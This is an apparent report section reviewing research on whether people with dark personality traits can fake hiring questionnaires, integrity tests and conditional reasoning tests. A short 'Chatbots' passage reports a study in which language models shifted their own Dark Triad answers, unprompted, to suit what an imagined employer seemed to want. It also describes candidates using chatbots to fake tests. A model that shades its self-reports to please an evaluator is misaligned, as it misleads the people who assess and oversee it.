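To fake a questionnaire, a person only has to guess well which answers will look best, which takes no charm or composure. Several experiments have found that people high in psychopathy lower their scores more than others do when faking. In *Effects of Positive Impression Management on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory*, Edens, Buffington and colleagues (2001) asked 186 people to complete a psychopathy questionnaire under standard instructions and again while trying to create a favourable impression. Those who scored highest under standard instructions lowered their scores the most.

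This does not establish that they were better at faking. Their scores had the most room to fall, so they would have dropped further even if everyone had given equally flattering answers. Some people also score unusually high the first time partly by chance, and they tend to score lower the second time even if they are not faking.

A cutoff applies to a candidate's final score, regardless of how much faking changed it. On this point, Kelsey, Rogers and Robinson (2015), in *Self-Report Measures of Psychopathy*, offer more worrying evidence. They asked jail detainees with moderate and high levels of psychopathy to make a good impression on three psychopathy questionnaires. The detainees lowered their average scores below those of college students and people in the general community, and the more psychopathic detainees generally lowered theirs more. Robinson and Rogers (2015), in *Empathy Faking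 in Psychopathic Offenders*, also found that male detainees could easily simulate high empathy.

An employer who used one of these questionnaires would have rated the average detainee as less psychopathic than the average student. The detainees did not need special talent to do this, since Walker and MacCann found that ordinary students can also lower their psychopathy scores substantially. A dark candidate who fakes only as well as those students can still score below most cutoffs. Dark candidates are therefore a problem for a questionnaire if they are more willing to fake, even if they are no more skilled at it.

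### Escaping detection on a questionnaire

Some personality tests include a validity scale, a set of items designed to catch people who distort their answers. To fake successfully on such a test, a candidate must look good without setting off the scale.

*Psychopathic traits and experimentally induced deception in self-report assessment* (Book, Holden and colleagues, 2006) found that psychopathic people had some advantage in faking. The study measured psychopathy in 201 students under standard instructions, then told them to fake either good or bad mental health on a different questionnaire. Among those faking good, the students who escaped detection had higher psychopathy scores than those who were caught. Psychopathy gave no such advantage in faking bad.

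MacNeil found only partial support for the idea that Machiavellian and psychopathic people fake better. In a sample of 166 students, Machiavellianism predicted success at faking good on two of three measures, psychopathy on one, and narcissism on none. Among 84 male prisoners, those who successfully faked good were almost the opposite of the cool, calculating deceivers whom employers might fear. They scored higher than unsuccessful fakers on a scale of carefree failure to plan and lower on a scale of resistance to stress.

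Larger and more varied samples give less reason to expect an advantage. *Susceptibility of the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (SRP 4) to Response Distortion* (Knack, Blais and colleagues, 2021) tested 384 men from the community and 99 men from a forensic outpatient programme. An attempt counted as successful only if a man changed his psychopathy score in the intended direction and went undetected by the validity scales. Men with higher initial psychopathy scores were no more likely to succeed. Requiring both is useful because people can also go undetected by hardly faking.

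*Psychopathy and deception*, a thesis from the University of Alabama, tested the validity scales of the MMPI-2-RF, a long personality inventory common in clinical and legal assessments. Two of these scales are meant to detect people who hide their problems. One worked about equally well at all levels of psychopathy. The other was better at catching people who scored high on "meanness", the callous part of psychopathy, than people who scored low. High scorers may have exaggerated their virtues too much, or the result could be specific to that scale.

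On balance, the experiments do not support a general talent for evading validity scales. Psychopathic students had an advantage on one test, but it did not appear among the men in Knack and colleagues' larger study. None of these participants had a job or their freedom at stake, so the experiments may not have motivated the most capable deceivers to do their best.

### Why psychopathic people claim fewer virtues

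Researchers have also looked at what psychopathic people do when nobody tells them to fake. In *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles*, Ray, Hall and colleagues (2013) pooled 45 studies that measured both psychopathy and distorted answering. Many used faking-good scales, which ask about admirable but uncommon behaviour, so a person who claims a great deal of it is probably exaggerating. If psychopathic people habitually tried to look better than they were, their scores on these scales should have been high.

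Total psychopathy correlated slightly negatively with faking good (−0.11) and positively with faking bad (0.27), which involves claiming unusual problems or symptoms. Ray and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people are often willing to admit to undesirable traits. However, the negative correlation with faking good came mainly from the impulsive-antisocial side of psychopathy (−0.16). The correlation was zero for the callous-interpersonal side, which poses the harder problem for screening.

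A low faking-good score may mean that someone is answering frankly, or that they do not share the usual wish to appear virtuous. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues tested these explanations in *The inverse relation between psychopathy and faking good* (2014), using data on 675 people. They reasoned that if faking good distorted psychopathy scores, statistically removing its influence should strengthen the link between psychopathy and antisocial behaviour. Instead, the links with delinquency, indirect aggression and alcohol and drug abuse became weaker. They concluded that low faking-good scores are part of the psychopathic personality itself and reflect a disregard for social convention.

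That reasoning works best if faking doesn't also distort the measures of antisocial behaviour. If people reported their own misconduct, differences in candour could have inflated its link with psychopathy, as they can in workplace surveys. Removing the influence of faking would then weaken the link even if faking were distorting the scores.

Even if Verschuere and colleagues are right about research volunteers, their explanation may fail when stakes are high. Someone who does not care about approval has little reason to claim improbable virtues in a confidential survey. But when a job or parole depends on approval, the same person's disregard for convention and truth may make them readier than others to claim those virtues. The jail detainees who made themselves look less psychopathic than students were at least able to change their answers when they had a reason to.

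Ray and colleagues raise similar doubts about their own results. Participants in the pooled studies answered in research settings, where they were promised confidentiality and had no obvious incentive to lie. The researchers also note that the relation might differ at the extreme, with moderately psychopathic people answering frankly and the most psychopathic ones not. A single correlation across the whole range would not show this.

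### The people who also deceive researchers

A more basic problem is that, to test whether people with dark traits are skilled deceivers, most researchers first identify those people with a questionnaire. Anyone who conceals their traits well enough on that questionnaire counts as normal.

Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 have strong dark traits, and that 30 of them are skilled deceivers, compared with 180 of the other 900. The true rates are 30% and 20%. If 20 of the 30 skilled deceivers with dark traits hide those traits on the questionnaire, the researchers will identify only 80 people with dark traits, of whom ten, or 12.5%, are skilled deceivers. They will count the other 20 among the people without strong dark traits, where 200 out of 920, or about 22%, are skilled. The study would conclude that people with dark traits are worse at deceiving, although they are actually better.

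Nobody knows how many participants hide their dark traits from researchers. Confidential research gives them little reason to, and Ray and colleagues' results suggest that many do not. But if some do, this could mask a real advantage in faking in studies that found none, including those of Wright and Knack. It could also mean that the link between Machiavellianism and intentions to fake partly reflects candour, because people who admit to one may be more willing to admit to the other.

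Researchers can reduce the problem by using something other than questionnaires to identify people with dark traits. Raskin used clinical diagnoses, and Kelsey and colleagues compared the questionnaires with the PCL-R. The two methods agreed only modestly, so they often identify different people.

However, studies of this kind usually recruit prisoners, because assessors need detailed records. This creates a different bias, since most prisoners have been caught at least once. These samples are unlikely to include people who have used deception to win jobs or power and have never been arrested, and such people may pass as normal in a questionnaire study.

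## Can test design prevent or expose faking?

Candidates with dark traits can usually get past a standard questionnaire with ordinary faking. Test designers have tried to make the flattering answer harder to identify, and to detect or deter faking.

### Forced choice

A forced-choice questionnaire stops candidates from simply rejecting every callous statement. It presents statements in small sets, and candidates must pick the one that describes them best. Designers match the statements in each set for how desirable they sound. An invented pair might read:

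- "I flatter people when I need something from them."
- "I soon stop feeling bad after upsetting someone."

The first statement reflects Machiavellianism and the second psychopathy. If a panel rates both at about 1.9 for desirability on a scale from 1 to 5, neither makes a candidate look good, so the designer hopes the candidate will choose the one that describes them better.

In the simplest scoring method, each choice between two statements earns a point for the trait behind the chosen one. Over 20 pairs that compare the same two traits, every candidate's two scores add up to 20, so a person high in both traits and a person low in both might each score 10 and 10. Such scores, called ipsative, show which of a person's traits is stronger, but an employer needs to know whether one candidate has more of a trait than another. Quasi-ipsative tests allow totals to differ between people. Other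 designers use item response theory, a set of statistical models that estimate how strongly each statement reflects its trait, then use all of a person's choices to estimate the most likely level of each trait.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) pooled 82 samples with 106,266 people, all tested on Big Five traits. The table shows how many standard deviations higher real applicants scored than non-applicants. The figures for ordinary ratings are averages from two earlier meta-analyses.

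| Trait | Ordinary ratings | Ipsative forced choice | Quasi-ipsative forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Openness | 0.31 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Martínez and Salgado conclude that forced choice resists faking, and they recommend the quasi-ipsative kind. The gaps shrank for most traits, but the quasi-ipsative tests did hardly better than ordinary ratings for conscientiousness. Applicants know that employers want hard workers, so two statements that sound equally good in general may still differ in how well they suit a job.

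The negative figures may also reflect faking, because a candidate who raises one score on an ipsative test must lower another. Among people who answered ipsative tests both honestly and while faking, faking raised conscientiousness scores by 1.08 standard deviations and extraversion scores by 0.87, and lowered agreeableness scores by 0.49. The drop is also a distortion, but averaging across the traits would make the test look resistant to faking.

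Some of the earlier evidence for forced choice is weaker than its sample size suggests. Martínez and Salgado point out that more than 120,000 of the people in the largest previous meta-analysis came from one study of a US Army test. The study's "honest" group took the test alongside real selection measures and probably believed the results counted. If both groups were faking, the small difference between them is little evidence that the test resists faking.

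### Forced choice with dark traits

Young (2018) applied the forced-choice method to dark traits in a doctoral dissertation at North Carolina State University, *Faking Resistance of a Forced-Choice Measure of the Dark Triad*. Young took statements from seven existing questionnaires and asked 12 people trained in psychological measurement to rate how desirable each one sounded on a five-point scale. The resulting test had 22 pairs of statements, and the ratings within a pair differed by an average of only 0.20 points.

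The analysis covered 705 American workers recruited online. They responded to the pairs, and to the same statements in agree-or-disagree form, first honestly and then as an ideal job applicant would. The best faker could win $10. Young scored the forced-choice answers with two item response models, the MUPP-2PL and the Thurstonian model. The table shows how far scores moved when people faked (*d*).

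| Trait | Ordinary ratings | Forced choice (MUPP-2PL) | Forced choice (Thurstonian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | +1.13 | +1.22 | +1.35 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.89 |
| Psychopathy | −0.36 | −0.50 | −1.17 |

Forced choice did not reduce faking on any of the three traits. With the Thurstonian model, the shifts in Machiavellianism and psychopathy were about three times as large as on ordinary ratings.

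The fakers' choices suggest why. They wanted to look confident, so they tended to pick the narcissistic statement when a pair contained one. For example, 550 of the 705 chose "I can make anybody believe anything I want them to" over "Rules are made to be broken". Each such choice also counted against psychopathy. Under the Thurstonian model, narcissism and psychopathy scores correlated at 0.17 when people answered honestly and at −0.93 when they faked. The faked scores on both scales mostly reflected the same preference for narcissistic statements, in nearly opposite directions.

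Harmful statements are hard to match for desirability because few other statements are rated as low. The raters gave psychopathy statements an average desirability of 1.59, Machiavellian statements 1.77 and narcissistic statements 2.96, while statements worded in the opposite, kindly direction averaged more than 4. A designer can pair two harmful statements, but the choice then mainly shows which kind of harm a person prefers, and someone with neither trait still has to pick one. The Thurstonian model estimates traits more accurately if some pairs combine a dark statement with a kind one, but those are also the pairs where a faker can most easily see the better answer.

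Desirability also depends on the job. The raters gave a desirability rating of 1.17 to a statement that people stupid enough to get ripped off usually deserve it. Young notes that someone imagining a sales job might think an employer would like that statement.

Faking also greatly changed the candidates' ranking. Across both formats, people's honest and faked scores correlated at only 0.10 to 0.38. Even at 0.38, someone who scores in the upper half when honest has a 62% chance of doing so when faking.

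At least a week after the first test, the workers reported their own misconduct at their current jobs. On ordinary ratings, the correlation between psychopathy and misconduct was 0.35 with honest scores and 0.20 with faked ones. On forced choice, it was 0.21 to 0.23 whether people faked or not. Forced choice therefore gives an employer little advantage, since faked scores predicted misconduct about equally well in both formats. The result was worse for narcissism. Under the Thurstonian model, its correlation with misconduct fell from 0.10 with honest scores to −0.16 with faked ones, so an employer who rejected the high scorers would have turned away people who reported slightly less misconduct than the rest.

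Valone and Meade (2024), in *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?*, report the same main result and conclude that forced choice is not a complete solution to faking, even when designers follow best practice. Meade supervised Young's dissertation, and the paper is probably the journal version of the same experiment, so it should not count as a second failure. One experiment, with volunteers who had just answered the same pairs honestly, can't rule out that a better set of pairs would work. But an employer has no good reason to assume that the gains on Big Five tests carry over to dark traits.

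### Lie scales

The Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised (PPI-R), a 154-item questionnaire, includes a lie scale (or faking-good scale) called Virtuous Responding. According to *Detecting faking-good response style in personality questionnaires with four choice alternatives*, the scale has 13 items, such as "I've never desired to hurt someone", and respondents answer each by choosing one of four options ranging from true to false.

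Some people really have never wanted to hurt anyone, though. Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019) summarise the evidence on scales of this type in *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*. Scores rise when people have a reason to fake, but they also tend to be higher among people whose acquaintances describe them as having good qualities and people who behave well when researchers observe them. A high score can therefore come from a liar or from an unusually decent person, and an employer cannot tell which from the score.

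*Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples* reports that half of the participants who scored below the cutoff on the Levenson psychopathy scale gave highly desirable answers on a separate five-item scale, compared with 12% of those above it. This could be because the low scorers were mostly decent, or because many of them were hiding psychopathic attitudes. An assessor who threw out everyone with highly desirable answers would have discarded half of the low scorers without knowing how many were lying.

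An assessor can also use the lie scale to correct people's scores rather than to reject them. The usual method statistically removes whatever the two scales share. Suppose that psychopathy scores correlate at 0.20 with later misconduct and at −0.40 with a lie scale. If the lie scale measured only deception, and deception were unrelated to misconduct, the correction would raise the psychopathy score's correlation with misconduct to about 0.22. If the lie scale partly measured real virtue, and so correlated at −0.20 with misconduct, the correction would remove some of the information that made the psychopathy score useful, and its correlation with misconduct would fall to about 0.13.

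The evidence points towards the second case. Verschuere and colleagues found that psychopathy's links with antisocial behaviour weakened after they removed faking-good scores. Young also cites Watts, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2016), who found little sign that distorted answers had weakened the links between psychopathy and relevant outcomes, so correcting for distortion would recover little. *Detecting Applicant Faking With a Context-Specific Overclaiming Questionnaire* reviews similar research on hiring and concludes that these scales are of little or no use.

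Candidates can also learn to beat a lie scale. Many of its items are easy to spot because few other questions ask whether a person has *never* done something common. A careful faker can admit to a few harmless faults, such as occasionally wanting to hurt someone, and still deny the callousness and rule-breaking that would keep them from getting the job.

### Overclaiming questionnaires

An overclaiming questionnaire is designed to detect lies that the tester can prove. It asks how well the candidate knows each term on a list, but some of the terms do not exist. The experiment in *Detecting Applicant Faking With a Context-Specific Overclaiming Questionnaire* used 36 real psychological terms, such as "Amygdala", and 12 invented ones, such as "Visnophobia".

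To separate exaggeration from knowledge, the tester converts the share of real terms and the share of invented terms that a person claims to know into positions on a bell curve. The average of the two positions measures overclaiming, and the first minus the second measures knowledge. Suppose Eva claims to know 80% of the real terms and 60% of the invented ones. These become 0.84 and 0.25, so she scores 0.55 for overclaiming and 0.59 for knowledge. Finn claims 60% and 10%, which become 0.25 and −1.28, for an overclaiming score of −0.51. Finn's knowledge score is 1.53, higher than Eva's, despite claiming to know fewer terms.

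In the experiment, 123 people answered honestly and then as if they were psychology students applying for a valuable scholarship. Overclaiming rose by 1.46 standard deviations, while the ability to tell real terms from invented ones stayed about the same. People who overclaimed more later admitted to more faking. This is encouraging, but faking was measured by self-report, and participants had been told to do whatever would win the scholarship.

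The terms in an overclaiming test need to suit the job. Dunlop and colleagues asked 252 people to answer both honestly and as applicants for a post as a graduate accounts clerk. When people answered as applicants, overclaiming rose by 0.75 standard deviations on topics relevant to the job and by 0.43 on irrelevant ones. Their overclaiming on relevant topics as applicants correlated at 0.39 with how much they had inflated their personality scores. This helps explain why an earlier study failed, since it gave a list of academic terms to people imagining they had applied for a job in a shop.

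The same team tested 519 real applicants for firefighting jobs in Western Australia, using a list of firefighting terms. Overclaiming correlated at 0.24 with a social desirability scale, 0.23 with a habit of choosing the most extreme flattering answer, and 0.21 with self-promotion and ingratiation in interviews. These correlations are weak, and none of the three comparison measures proves faking. Overclaimers even scored slightly higher on honesty-humility (0.10). The researchers took this to mean that overclaimers had inflated those answers too, which is plausible but impossible to check without knowing how honest the applicants were.

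The best reason to take overclaiming seriously comes from the team's third study, in which 259 people went through a simulated selection process. Those who overclaimed more during selection behaved worse afterwards. However, in a study by Watts, Kuzmich and colleagues (2021), overclaiming on a list designed for sales jobs did not predict later sales.

A more basic problem with using invented technical terms to detect faking on dark-trait tests is that pretending to know a term is different from denying that one enjoys humiliating people. A candidate who expects trick items can claim to know only the terms they recognise and still lie about everything else. The method also stops working once applicants share the invented terms, so an employer would have to keep writing new ones.

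### Warnings

Test administrators can warn candidates that the test can detect faking and that anyone caught will be disqualified. This is meant to reduce the motive to fake without changing the questions. Young reports two reasons to doubt that warnings work. Researchers had not adequately tested them on real applicants, who may react differently from volunteers. And in an experiment by Fisher, Robie and colleagues (2018), warnings had no effect on faking among people high in psychopathy, although forced choice did reduce it.

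A warning against faking could make a screen worse if it deters most candidates but not the very psychopathic ones the employer most wants to find. Suppose a very psychopathic candidate has an honest score two standard deviations above the average and fakes it down to 0.5. If other candidates lower their scores by 0.6 on average, this candidate still stands 1.1 standard deviations above them and outscores about 86% of them. If a warning cuts the others' faking to 0.2 but doesn't change this candidate's, the gap shrinks to 0.7 and the candidate outscores only about 76%. The candidate is then harder to detect, even though answers are more honest on average.

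Warnings also depend on candidates believing that faking can be detected. Candidates who know how often lie scales confuse virtuous people with dishonest ones have little reason to believe this.

### Chatbots

All these methods assume that the candidate is answering alone. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models adjust their own Dark Triad answers to suit a situation. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.3, about 1,000 everyday scenarios for each trait. Each scenario had four possible responses, two that showed the trait and two that did not.

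The models first answered after being promised that nobody would judge them, and then as candidates for a job at a psychological treatment centre. Without being told to fake, all seven scored lower on psychopathy as candidates, though some had started close to zero. Most also scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism. When the job was instead to lead a harsh restructuring, most scored higher on those two traits. They had inferred from a short job description what kind of person the employer seemed to want.

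When the researchers openly asked for a ruthless profile in a further test, most models raised their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores by more than 70 percentage points. Safety filters sometimes interfered, and in the harshest conditions GPT-4.1 left out or blocked between 37% and 61% of its answers. But these filters hinder people who want to look worse, not candidates who want to look kind, because developers already train their models to give the answers those candidates want.

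Popa and colleagues studied how models describe themselves, not how well a chatbot can answer for a candidate. Still, a candidate who takes a test at home can paste the questions and the job advertisement into a chatbot, which could then supply much of the ability that faking takes. Differences in faking would then depend more on willingness to cheat. Since people high in Machiavellianism report stronger intentions to fake, easy access to a chatbot may help them more than it helps scrupulous candidates.

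Forced choice looks especially vulnerable to chatbots, because it relies on people finding it hard to tell which of two matched statements suits the job. The options in this experiment's scenarios were not matched for desirability, so it did not test how well a model would do on matched pairs. Young's volunteers, though, faked such pairs without help. A candidate could also ask a chatbot to admit a few believable faults, which would defeat many lie scales, or to pick out made-up technical terms. The scholarship experiment prevented this by using paper questionnaires under laboratory conditions, where nobody could look anything up.

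An employer who relies on a questionnaire has a strong reason to supervise it, because supervision stops candidates from consulting a chatbot during the test. It does not stop them from rehearsing with one the night before. If the first round must be online, the employer can ask shortlisted candidates to repeat part of it in person and question them about large changes in their answers. This may catch people who let a chatbot answer and paid no attention to what it chose, although a candidate who remembers the profile can give it again.

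## Do integrity tests work on people who want to pass them?

Employers were trying to screen out dishonest candidates long before psychologists coined the term Dark Triad. The Reid Report, an early integrity test, dates from 1951, and by the end of the 1980s American employers could choose from more than 40 integrity tests. These tests aim to predict theft, rule-breaking and other harmful conduct at work. Researchers have compared the scores of many thousands of real applicants with their later behavior. Dark trait questionnaires lack this kind of evidence.

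Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) distinguish two kinds of integrity test in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*. Overt tests ask directly about dishonesty. The test vendor Criteria Corp gives as typical questions whether the candidate has ever stolen anything and how common the candidate thinks workplace fraud is. The second question may also reveal dishonesty, because people who steal may assume that most others do too. Personality-based tests, also called covert tests, disguise their purpose by asking about traits such as dependability, hostility and sociability. In an invented example, agreeing with the statement "I get restless when I have to follow a routine" would lower the score. Ones and colleagues suspect that these tests mostly measure conscientiousness.

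### The dispute over how well they predict

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones and colleagues, 1993) pooled 665 correlations between integrity scores and either job performance or misconduct. The average correlation for misconduct was 0.47, where a positive figure means that people with more honest scores misbehaved less. That average combines very different kinds of study, as the results for overt tests show. All the figures include statistical corrections.

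| Outcome | Applicants | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| General misconduct, admitted at the time of the test | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Theft, admitted at the time of the test | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| General misconduct, recorded or reported by others later | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Theft, recorded or reported by others later | 0.13 | 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.99 is too high to be evidence that the test predicts misconduct. The employees took the test and admitted their misconduct at about the same time, so both sets of answers probably reflected how candid they were. Applicants had more reason to be guarded in both, and the correlation among applicants was less than half as large.

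Employers need to know how well applicants' scores predict misconduct that other people later observe. That correlation was 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones, the latter from 62 samples with 76,835 applicants. Overt tests were much worse at predicting theft alone, although many of their questions are about theft. Most thieves are never caught, which weakens any correlation with recorded theft. But Ones and colleagues calculated that even if theft records were very unreliable, correcting for this would raise the correlation only from 0.13 to about 0.20. They could not explain why overt tests predicted general misconduct so much worse among employees than among applicants.

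*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) was less favourable. It applied stricter standards and kept 104 studies. On average, integrity test scores had a correlation of 0.26 with misconduct, or 0.32 after correction for errors in measuring misconduct. The corrected correlation was 0.42 when people reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when the data came from employee records, and 0.11 when other people reported it.

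The two teams therefore agree that self-reported outcomes make integrity tests look better, but disagree about how much validity remains when those outcomes are excluded. If scores and misconduct follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.39 means that a worker who scores in the less honest half has a 63% chance of being in the worse half for misconduct. At a correlation of 0.15, the chance is 55%.

Statistical corrections explain only part of this gap. Ones and colleagues corrected for errors in measuring misconduct and for range restriction. Range restriction occurs because employers tend to reject or dismiss the least honest people, so those who remain differ less in honesty than the original applicants did, which shrinks the correlation. Van Iddekinge and colleagues did not correct for range restriction in their main estimates because few studies reported the necessary data. Removing that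 correction from the earlier estimates, at its average size, would lower 0.39 to about 0.32 and 0.29 to about 0.24, both still well above 0.15.

A more contentious explanation is the use of test publishers' data. Publishers profit from high validity figures, and Ones and colleagues relied heavily on what publishers and test authors sent them. Only 247 of their 665 correlations came from published studies or reviews. They found almost no difference between published and unpublished results, but a publisher's study can appear in a journal too. Van Iddekinge and colleagues instead compared studies by author and found a corrected correlation with job performance of 0.27 in publishers' studies and 0.12 in other people's.

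Ones and colleagues replied in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012) that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. They also argued that a difference between publishers' results and other researchers' does not prove bias, since publishers might, for example, have access to larger groups of applicants or run their tests more carefully. The publishers objected in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012), among other things, that the analysis gave an incomplete account of how well the tests resist faking.

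In a rejoinder, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), Van Iddekinge and colleagues reported that they could obtain only some of the earlier team's studies, and that about 30% of those met their standards. Some types of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high results, with corrected correlations of up to 0.80 in studies involving the polygraph.

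Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to settle the dispute by comparing only studies that followed applicants over time and did not rely on self-reports. They concluded that the exclusion rules, the corrections and chance were all unlikely explanations for the gap between the two teams' estimates. They could not trace the cause because neither team had documented every estimate it used. A later re-estimate for job performance averaged the two teams' figures, 0.44 and 0.18 after further adjustment, to get 0.31. That is a reasonable working number, but it does not resolve the dispute. The lower estimates are safer for screening, because an employer who wrongly trusts the higher ones will put too much faith in a pass.

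### Faking and coaching

Overt tests look easy to fake because almost all candidates can tell that they should express disapproval of theft. The US Office of Personnel Management makes this point in *Integrity/Honesty Tests*, but it also describes the tests as valid predictors of misconduct.

In *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking* (1996), Alliger, Lilienfeld and Mitchell gave every participant an overt test and a covert one. One group simply took them, a second tried to look good, and three more received coaching for the overt test, the covert test or both. The coaching consisted of simple rules for answering and tips for avoiding high scores on the scales that detect faking. Coaching clearly improved scores on the overt test, while the covert test was resistant to both coaching and faking.

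The experiment's result is encouraging for covert tests, but it used only one. If most covert tests measure conscientiousness, many should be easy to fake, because people readily exaggerate that trait when they want a job. A covert test is probably hard to fake only when candidates cannot tell which answers show conscientiousness.

Real applicants have a strong incentive to fake, but their scores still predicted misconduct that others recorded. Ones and colleagues infer that any faking that occurs does not destroy the tests' validity. The data support this for applicants in general. However, scores could still correlate with misconduct even if the most dishonest candidates all passed, and researchers can follow only the applicants who were hired.

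Other studies of applicants are harder to interpret. In *Pre-employment integrity testing across multiple industries*, scores were related to misconduct among 2,456 Israeli job applicants in eight industries, but the applicants reported the misconduct themselves.

Richard Griffith argues in a letter published by SHRM, the American human resources association, that integrity tests may even select for skilled deception. They screen out clumsy fakers and admit good ones, who are more likely to misbehave at work, according to research he cites. Whether this happens depends on how many honest people also pass. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are dishonest, and a test rejects 60 of them and 200 of the honest ones, dishonest people make up 40 of the 740 who pass, or about 5%, down from 10% of applicants. But those 40 are the best liars, and an employer who relaxes other checks because they passed could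 end up worse off.

### Honesty-Humility

The Honesty-Humility scale closely resembles an overt integrity test. In one item, respondents say whether they would steal a million dollars if there were no chance of getting caught. Other items cover flattery, greed and entitlement, so the scale comes closer to measuring the dark traits than most integrity tests do.

Honesty-Humility is no harder to fake, and real applicants score much higher on it than similar people with nothing at stake. Anglim and colleagues found that applicants' scores still predicted later misconduct, but the misconduct was self-reported. In Van Iddekinge and colleagues' analysis, integrity tests predicted self-reported misconduct nearly three times as well as misconduct in employee records. If the same is true of Honesty-Humility, its scores could seem to hold up under faking partly because people who lie on the test also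 lie about their misconduct.

### Tests disguised as logic problems

A conditional reasoning test hides its purpose more thoroughly. Candidates believe they are solving logic problems, but the test measures which justifications for hostility seem reasonable to them. The best-known version, the Conditional Reasoning Test for Aggression, has 22 scored problems and three real logic problems that help disguise its purpose.

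*Revisiting the Faking Issues of the CRT-A with Koreans* (Park and Lee, 2019) reproduces a sample question that asks for the biggest problem with the principle of "an eye for an eye". Two of the four answers make no sense, and nearly everyone ignores them. The other two are that the principle offers no friendly way to settle a conflict, and that people must wait for an attack before they can strike. Someone who sees retaliation as natural is more likely to find the last answer logical. Other questions look for different biases, such as seeing every dealing with other people as a contest for dominance.

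The test's developers, James, McIntyre and colleagues (2005), report an average uncorrected correlation of 0.44 with aggressive behaviour across 11 studies in *A Conditional Reasoning Measure for Aggression*. That is higher than the corrected figures for integrity tests and outside records, but the dispute over publishers' data is a reason to want independent confirmation.

LeBreton, Barksdale and colleagues found in *Measurement issues associated with conditional reasoning tests* (2007) that people could not fake the conditional reasoning test as long as they did not know its purpose. Job applicants also scored about the same as students and existing employees, which is rarely true of ordinary questionnaires. In a paper with the same title, Bowler, Cope and Bowler (2013) found that a similar test for addiction was harder to fake than a self-report questionnaire.

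Telling people a test's purpose changes their answers, but early experiments did not show whether it helps them look better. Park and Lee told 107 students that the test measured personality and asked them to choose the most logical answers. They picked 5.56 aggressive answers on average, compared with 6.08 in a control group, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. These students had no reason to look good, so the result is weak evidence about how motivated candidates would answer.

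Later experiments gave people a motive to fake and explained how the test works. Among 162 American students, those who answered normally chose 4.9 aggressive answers on average, and those who imagined wanting a job chose 4.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who were also taught how the problems work, with three examples, chose only 1.3. Schoen, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *IT'S A TRAP! Faking and faking detection on conditional reasoning tests*, ran three studies with more than 600 participants and found that people needed some training to fake a good score, and that just naming the trait was not enough.

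Schoen and colleagues also tested trap problems that flag people who try to fake. In a typical trap, the clearly logical answer sounds harsh and the kind-sounding answer is unrealistic, so candidates who look for the kindest option instead of solving the problem choose the unrealistic one. The traps identified attempts to look good even when they failed.

This makes conditional reasoning the most promising of these methods against an unprepared candidate. A prepared candidate can fake the test after reading a short explanation that is already in print. A chatbot could probably supply that explanation, or recognise the format and choose the answers. The test also measures aggression, so it could miss someone who exploits people coldly but doesn't find revenge especially reasonable.

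### From petty theft to abuse of power

Of the 665 correlations that Ones and colleagues gathered, 503 came from service industries, particularly shops and supermarkets. The misconduct they pooled included lateness, absence, drug use, fights and theft. Much of this behavior is impulsive and brings little lasting benefit, so a test that predicts it may mainly detect poor self-control.

A Machiavellian might therefore do well on an integrity test. Experts describe the type as disagreeable but highly conscientious, so such a person could truthfully claim to be punctual, careful and hard-working, and each of those answers would raise their score on a personality-based test. An overt test might not catch them either, since someone who wants to control an organisation has little reason to commit petty theft and may sincerely despise people who do.

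Some evidence points the other way. Ones and colleagues found that integrity tests correlated with misconduct at 0.68 in highly complex jobs, compared with 0.40 in moderately complex jobs and 0.43 in simple ones. They had expected the tests to work less well in complex jobs, where people might fake more skilfully and hide misconduct more easily. To explain the result, they speculated that people in complex jobs have less supervision, and so more opportunity to misbehave.

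However, the figure for complex jobs comes from only 21 correlations and 2,246 people, and most studies did not describe the jobs well enough to classify. Ones and colleagues also did not separate self-reported from recorded misconduct when they compared levels of complexity, so candid answers may have inflated the result. Nor does a complex job necessarily give someone much power over others, since an engineer may do highly complex work and have no staff.

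To find out whether integrity tests can predict strategic abuse of power, researchers would need to test people before they gain power and follow them for years. They would also need a better outcome measure than disciplinary records, because a person who rises high enough can often influence who investigates complaints and what goes on file.

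## How do dark candidates fare in job interviews?

An interviewer can notice evasions and ask for details when an answer is vague, which isn't possible with a questionnaire. But an interview also lets candidates use charm and confidence, which seems to benefit narcissists. There is much less evidence on psychopathic and Machiavellian candidates, and it does not show a clear advantage for either.

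### Why interviewers like narcissists

Paulhus, Westlake and colleagues (2013), in *Self-presentation style in job interviews*, filmed 72 people playing job applicants. Some expected an expert interviewer and others a non-expert. When they expected an expert, who should be better at seeing through boasts, people low in narcissism tended to promote themselves less, but narcissists promoted themselves more. Peter Harms, one of the researchers, told Open magazine that narcissists who feel challenged "tend to double down" (*Narcissism pays*). The interviewer's expertise made no difference to ingratiation, such as flattery.

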